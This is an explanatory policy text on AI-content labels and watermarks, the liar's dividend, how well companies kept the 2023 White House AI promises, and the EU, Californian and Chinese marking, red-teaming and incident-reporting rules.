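Meta once put the label "Made with AI" on images that its systems had flagged. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that some users objected that their pictures had been wrongly flagged, and that Meta hurriedly changed the wording to "AI Info". The new wording is less accusatory towards photographers but also less informative for viewers. Like a positive result from a watermark detector, it doesn't distinguish a picture that AI created from one that AI retouched.

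People tend to assume that text labeled "AI-generated" was written entirely by AI. When Altay and Gilardi left the label unexplained, people reacted much as they did when told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label had no significant effect when people were told that a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved the style. A label that distinguished editing from full generation might therefore avoid some undeserved distrust.

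The EU's Transparency Code includes standard icons for labelling AI content. In user tests, versions with explicit words did better. Viewers who see only a symbol have to guess what AI did, and Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that many would overestimate its role.

Platforms could instead warn people that content is misleading, which addresses the harm more directly. Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling false AI content as false, not only as AI-generated. In Wittenberg and colleagues' second experiment, a label that combined "generated using artificial intelligence" with a warning that the image could mislead lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. But software can add an AI label when it finds a mark, whereas a person has to check a claim before calling it misleading. Fact-checkers can do that for only a small share of posts, so these warnings can supplement AI labels but can't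 easily replace them.

### The liar's dividend

As people learn that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can more plausibly call it fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. A mistaken AI label or a forged watermark on the recording makes the lie easier.

Clark and Lewandowsky put a false deepfake warning on a real video. In the bribery experiment, the share of people who judged the official guilty because of the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. In the experiment with the vegan influencer, it fell from 83.3% to 78.9%, and the difference in average guilt ratings was not statistically significant. The false warning did little to convince people that the influencer's video was fake, which may explain the weaker effect. In both experiments the warning seemed to come from the platform, so the results don't show how well a denial from the accused would work.

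General warnings can also weaken real evidence. In the bribery experiment, some people's only warning was a reminder that deepfake videos exist. They were not significantly more likely to think the real video was fake, but their average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to 3. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings for this reason. AI labels on individual items may not spread doubt in the same way, since Altay and Gilardi found that the labels did not reduce people's trust in news or journalists.

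A signed record from a camera could help an honest witness answer a false claim that their footage is fake. YouTube labels some videos "Captured with a camera" when their C2PA data support it. But no public experiment appears to have tested whether camera-signed photographs make people less likely to dismiss real evidence.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people confused the credibility of a provenance record with the credibility of the content. A camera signature might therefore lead people to believe a false caption on a real photograph. If signatures became common, people might also start to distrust the many genuine photographs without one, much as they may trust a false post more because it has no AI label. A useful experiment would show people genuine and fake photographs, some signed and some unsigned, along with a denial from the person accused, and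 measure whom they believe.

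## How far companies kept the promises, and what has become law

The White House never published a check on the 2023 promises, so outside researchers Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had kept them. Several places now legally require AI content to be marked, and some developers must also test their models and report serious incidents.

### A scorecard for the 2023 promises

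Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on their original wording. A company earned a point if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it. The table shows how many companies earned each point for the three practices.

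| Practice | What the company had to show | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal red-teaming | 7 |
| | External red-teaming | 8 |
| | Attention to every risk on the White House list | 2 |
| Information sharing | Sharing with other companies | 9 (56.3%) |
| | Sharing with governments | 2 (12.5%) |
| | Membership of a forum or similar body | 16 |
| | Membership of one that shares information on risks | 7 |
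| Marking | A mark for audio | 14 |
| | A mark for images or video | 15 |
| | A tool for checking content | 15 |
| | Work on common standards | 15 |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every listed risk. One of those risks is a model's ability to copy itself. In 2024, Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this. Meta replied that it did test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which might be a precursor to self-copying.

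OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies with evidence of sharing non-public information with a government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium run by that institute, which was enough to earn the point for joining a forum. The Frontier Model Forum's formal information-sharing agreement came in March 2025, too late to affect the scores.

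Marking had the highest average score of the eight commitments, at 92.2%, but that figure is inflated because companies that made no audio or images got full points. The eight companies that did make them averaged 83.9%. Apple scored zero, but it has since adopted SynthID for images from its AI features.

Companies also received the points for marking AI content if they had a mechanism, regardless of how well it worked or how few of their products used it. The 2025 study of 50 image generators examined the products themselves and found machine-readable marks in only 38% of the generators.

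The lowest average was for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report it as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, apparently because they count Palantir's points in only one of the two figures.

### What the scores leave out

A company that published nothing about an indicator scored zero, even if it had done the work. This seriously limits the scores, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company may also have good reason not to disclose how it watches for spies among its staff. Wang and colleagues respond that most companies could disclose more without weakening their security, since at least one company had provided evidence for each of the security indicators.

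Amazon, for example, got no point for external red-teaming. In a January 2025 email replying to the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, Schrantz (2025) wrote on Amazon's behalf that the company had worked with other firms on ways to test its Nova models for weapons risks and deception. The zero may therefore have reflected how little Amazon had published. The email isn't strong evidence either, but it shows how a score could change even if the company's behaviour didn't.

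In its answer to the same request, Google listed a research computing programme, a safety benchmark, an international pledge and similar projects under information sharing. None of these is a warning to another developer about a particular threat, though they may be useful. Meta had claimed to meet the same promise by publishing information about its models, but Wang and colleagues did not accept this as sharing. The promise to "work toward" sharing is loose enough that all these answers are arguable.

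A full score can also mislead, because a yes-or-no indicator can show that a test took place but not whether anyone had time to act on the result. OpenAI earned every point for red-teaming, but Transformer cited a Washington Post report that the company had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in a week. A whistleblower told the Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

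The study also can't show what the companies would have done without signing. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the rest. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's existing business practices fitted the promises better. Microsoft's AI red team, for example, was five years old by then. Measuring the effect of signing would require comparing each company's behaviour with its earlier behaviour, or with that of similar companies that did not sign.

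Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises state what evidence would show a company has kept them, and that companies report their progress, perhaps six months after signing. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done about it. The page makes the company's claims easier to check but does not verify them.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which public authorities enforce, divides the work of marking AI content between providers and deployers. A provider, meaning a company that offers an AI system under its own name, must put a mark that software can read on the audio, images, video and text the system generates, and must provide a way to detect it. A deployer, meaning an organisation or professional that uses the system, must visibly label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest.

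Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers had until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the market, so it is too early to judge how well companies are complying. Content generated before 2 August needs no mark, but a public-interest text that AI wrote before then needs a label if someone publishes it later.

The Act exempts AI that only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user put in. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give examples.

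| No mark required | Mark required |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar or translating a text | Summarising a text, or rewriting it so that its style, structure and meaning change |
| Removing dust spots or red-eye from a photograph | Removing a person or object in a way that changes what the picture means |
| Blurring a face | Replacing a face |
| Transcribing a conversation | Imitating a particular person's voice |

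The Commission treats translation as exempt, but the law still allows companies to mark translated text. A student who has a chatbot translate an essay may therefore come under suspicion because of the watermark.

The guidelines also exclude source code, very short outputs such as image captions, and messages that only machines read. Companies need not mark strictly technical material that stays inside an organisation if they take precautions against leaks.

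The rules also cover providers outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU. This may cause difficulty for OpenAI, which by default watermarks ChatGPT's text only for users in the EU. The guidelines excuse incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU only for systems that are not on the EU market, so the exception does not apply to ChatGPT. The EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether a text generated in New York and read in Paris needs a mark.

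Article 50 also leaves out two groups that strongly affect whether viewers see a label. Private individuals who use AI for non-professional purposes are not deployers, so they need not label their deepfakes. Platforms that only distribute other people's content are not deployers either. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks, but Article 50 does not require it. The Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to reduce risks such as disinformation, and marks can help them do so. The provider of an image generator must therefore mark a fake picture of a flood, but a private user can post it without a label and a platform can strip the metadata, as all eight platforms did in the Washington Post's test.

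News publishers have an exemption for AI-written text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Freshfields says that under the Transparency Code a publisher must name the person responsible and document how its reviews work, but need not record each review. An authority could confirm that a publisher has a review process, but would find it harder to prove that nobody had read a particular article.

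### The two-layer rule

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), or Transparency Code, is one recognised way to comply with Article 50. For audio, images, video and text inside files such as PDFs, it requires both digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Its stated reason is that no single technique yet meets all four of the Act's requirements for marking: that it be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (able to work across different companies' systems). The Code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026) concludes that only C2PA meets the Code's criteria.

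There are two exceptions. Plain text needs only a watermark, and only above the 200-token threshold. A single layer is enough for a system built into a product, such as a car's navigation system, if the output cannot leave that product. Companies may add fingerprinting or logging, but can't rely on those alone. A company may replace the two layers with another technique, even a single one, if it can prove the alternative works at least as well.

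The Code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-positive rate. Under it, companies should keep error rates low and use marks that withstand screenshots, compression, paraphrasing, translation and deliberate attacks, but only as far as is technically feasible. A text watermark that paraphrasing usually removes could therefore comply if nobody has a better one. Tying the standard to feasibility lets it rise as the technology improves, but makes it hard to say in advance what would break the rule. Until there are recognised benchmarks, companies test their own marks and authorities can review the results.

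Signatories also agree to try to preserve metadata marks on files that users give their systems, to forbid customers from removing such marks, and not to sell tools for getting around marks. For open-source models, they need only mention the practice in the documentation, which is a weak safeguard when users can leave out the marking software.

The rules on detectors are stricter. A company must offer its detector free of charge, although one with fewer than a million monthly users may charge very heavy users of an expensive service. Regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups get unlimited free checks. Google can therefore keep its daily cap for the general public but not for these groups.

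Anyone who checks a file can ask for a signed record of the result, with the time and a hash of the file. This could help someone wrongly accused because of a detector's result. When Google changed its detector's result for five politicians' photographs to "Unsure", such a record would have proved the earlier result.

### Sharing the detectors

Someone who wants to check a suspicious picture may now have to try Google's detector, then Meta's, then others. The Code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, using at least one of four options:

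1. A standard access method lets one checking tool send a query to the relevant companies' detectors and interpret their answers.
2. A publicly readable "signpost" in the content tells the tool which company's detector to use.
3. A group of signatories runs a joint detector that any other signatory can join.
4. The company uses another solution that works comparably well.

The final text makes a publicly readable watermark optional for audio, images and video, although Freshfields says an earlier draft would have required one.

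The choice affects accuracy as well as convenience. Suppose that a tool sends every picture to 20 detectors, each of which wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked pictures. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them raises a false alarm is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

or about 20 times the rate for a single detector. A signpost avoids most of this problem, because the tool runs only the detector that the signpost names. But an attacker who can read the signpost may also be able to remove it or add a false one, so the tool still needs another way to check pictures without a signpost. The Code asks for safeguards against misuse and does not allow the signpost to weaken the main watermark.

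Shared detection will save time for fact-checkers, but it won't help with content from tools that add no mark.

### Signatories and penalties

According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, and 266 had signed by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the marking section and 219 the section on visible labels, so 56 had signed both. The signatories of the marking section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Black Forest Labs also signed, which could help because the 2025 study often found no watermark in products that other companies had built on its models.

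Only six of the 16 companies that made the White House promises are on the list, including Cohere. Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Nvidia and Stability AI are missing, although all five offer tools that generate images or video.

Companies do not breach the Act by not signing the Code, and these companies may well be marking their content. But the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that companies outside the Code must show by other means that they comply. They may have to compare their own measures with the Code's, and they can expect more requests for information. Signatories can withdraw, but they then lose the easier treatment. The Code adds no duties beyond the Act, and the Commission's AI Office will review it at least every two years, according to the Commission's introductory page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of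 AI-Generated Content*.

National authorities enforce most of Article 50. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT and Gemini. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000.

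### Marking rules in California and China

California and China have gone further than Article 50 in one respect, because both place duties on platforms.

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2026, or December for older systems | August 2026 for generators, January 2027 for platforms | September 2025 |
| Content | Audio, images, video and text | Audio, images and video | Audio, images, video, text and virtual scenes |
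| Hidden mark | Required; the Code asks for two layers in most cases | Required | Required in metadata; watermarks encouraged |
| Visible label | Deployers label deepfakes and some texts | Generators must offer users the option | Generators must label content that might mislead the public |
| Platforms | Encouraged to preserve marks | Must show available provenance data and not knowingly strip it | Must look for marks and label what they find |

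California's AI Transparency Act (2024) covers AI generators with more than a million monthly users. Companies must put a hidden mark in the content that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation, and they must offer a free detector. They can be fined $5,000 a day for each violation. A 2025 amendment delayed the law's start from January to August 2026 and added duties for large platforms. It also requires camera and phone makers to offer a way to mark genuine recordings on devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028.

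China's labelling measures (2025) set out three levels of certainty for platforms. If a platform finds a mark in the metadata, it labels the content as AI-generated. If there is no mark but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration, but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated. The third level can catch fakes from tools that add no marks, but the platform has to judge from the content itself, so it can wrongly flag genuine work.

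China's labelling measures allow a company to provide AI-generated content without a visible label if a user asks for it and the company makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. The company must keep a record for at least six months. The measures also forbid anyone from maliciously removing or forging labels.

### Legal duties to test and report

Red-teaming is now partly a legal duty. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary code for these models, published in July 2025, calls for independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. It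 also sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first incident report, depending on the harm.

Meta declined to sign that code in 2025, but the Act's duties still apply to the company. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require them to use any. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also forbids materially false statements about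 catastrophic risk, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

This makes it riskier for a company to exaggerate its testing than it was under the 2023 promises. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from public records requests, which addresses, at the state level, one of the concerns the Frontier Model Forum's director raised with Congress.

Neither law requires a developer to warn its competitors about a new jailbreak. A regulator that receives a report could pass on a warning, but sharing between companies still depends mainly on the Forum's voluntary agreement.

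### The White House accord of 2026

The US federal government still relies on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that lets the government spend up to a month before release examining the most advanced models for national security risks, if the developer agrees (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2026). The White House reviewed the details with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. It had no plans to show them to anyone outside a select group of companies, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

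In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework, in a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Some secrecy is justified, because a list of test questions about weapons could help an attacker, and developers might train their models to pass a published test. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish what kinds of risk it examines, how long it takes and what happens if a model does badly. Without that information, outsiders cannot check the companies' behaviour against the framework the way Wang and colleagues checked it against the 2023 promises.

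On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, a broader set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. All but SpaceX also made the 2023 promises.

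Auditing would be a clear improvement on the situation in 2023, when outsiders had to rely on whatever a company chose to publish. An auditor with access to internal records could find out whether a red-team exercise took place, what it found and whether anyone fixed the faults. The auditor could also distinguish a company that did nothing from one that did the work but did not disclose it, which Wang and colleagues could not.

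The audits' effectiveness will depend on their terms. Auditors need standards to audit against, but the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies will also choose their own auditors, as they already choose many of their external testers. Auditors of company accounts have a similar conflict of interest, but they have legal duties and can be punished for misconduct. If the AI auditors report only to the company, the public will learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

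### Voluntary or binding rules

Voluntary rules are quicker to introduce than laws. The White House obtained the first promises from companies in July 2023 without waiting for Congress, while the EU's marking duty did not apply to older systems until December 2026. Several people told Transformer in 2024 that the promises were a good first step because they were fast and flexible and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. Amazon's Shannon Kellogg said the promises had become a foundation for work with governments around the world. Wang and colleagues add that a voluntary scheme lets companies try different methods and pursue aims other than avoiding legal trouble.

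Flexibility is especially valuable when nobody knows which method works best. A law that had fixed the details of text watermarking in 2023 might have locked companies into a version of the green list that distorts a model's choice of words. Voluntary action can also produce results. Google was watermarking images and text before any EU law required it.

A voluntary rule can't bind a company that refuses to sign, and it may put a company that does more than its rivals at a disadvantage. OpenAI, for example, held back its text watermark until EU law required a mark from its competitors too. Similarly, a developer that spends an extra month on red-teaming may lose customers to one that doesn't.

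Binding rules also have weaknesses. Their wording can be vague, such as "technically feasible", and lawmakers can postpone them, as they did in the EU and California. A company may do only what the law requires, as OpenAI did when it made text marking the default only in the EU. Fines won't deter companies if the authorities lack the staff or skill to check compliance.

The Transparency Code combines the two approaches. The law sets the duty and the penalty, while experts can revise the technical methods without new legislation, and a company can use a different method if it can show that it works. This suits marking because an authority can generate a thousand images and count how many marks its detector finds. Red-teaming is harder to regulate this way because an authority can confirm that a company ran its tests but can't easily tell whether the testers tried hard enough. Rules for red-teaming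 therefore depend more on giving capable outsiders access and time, and letting them publish their findings.
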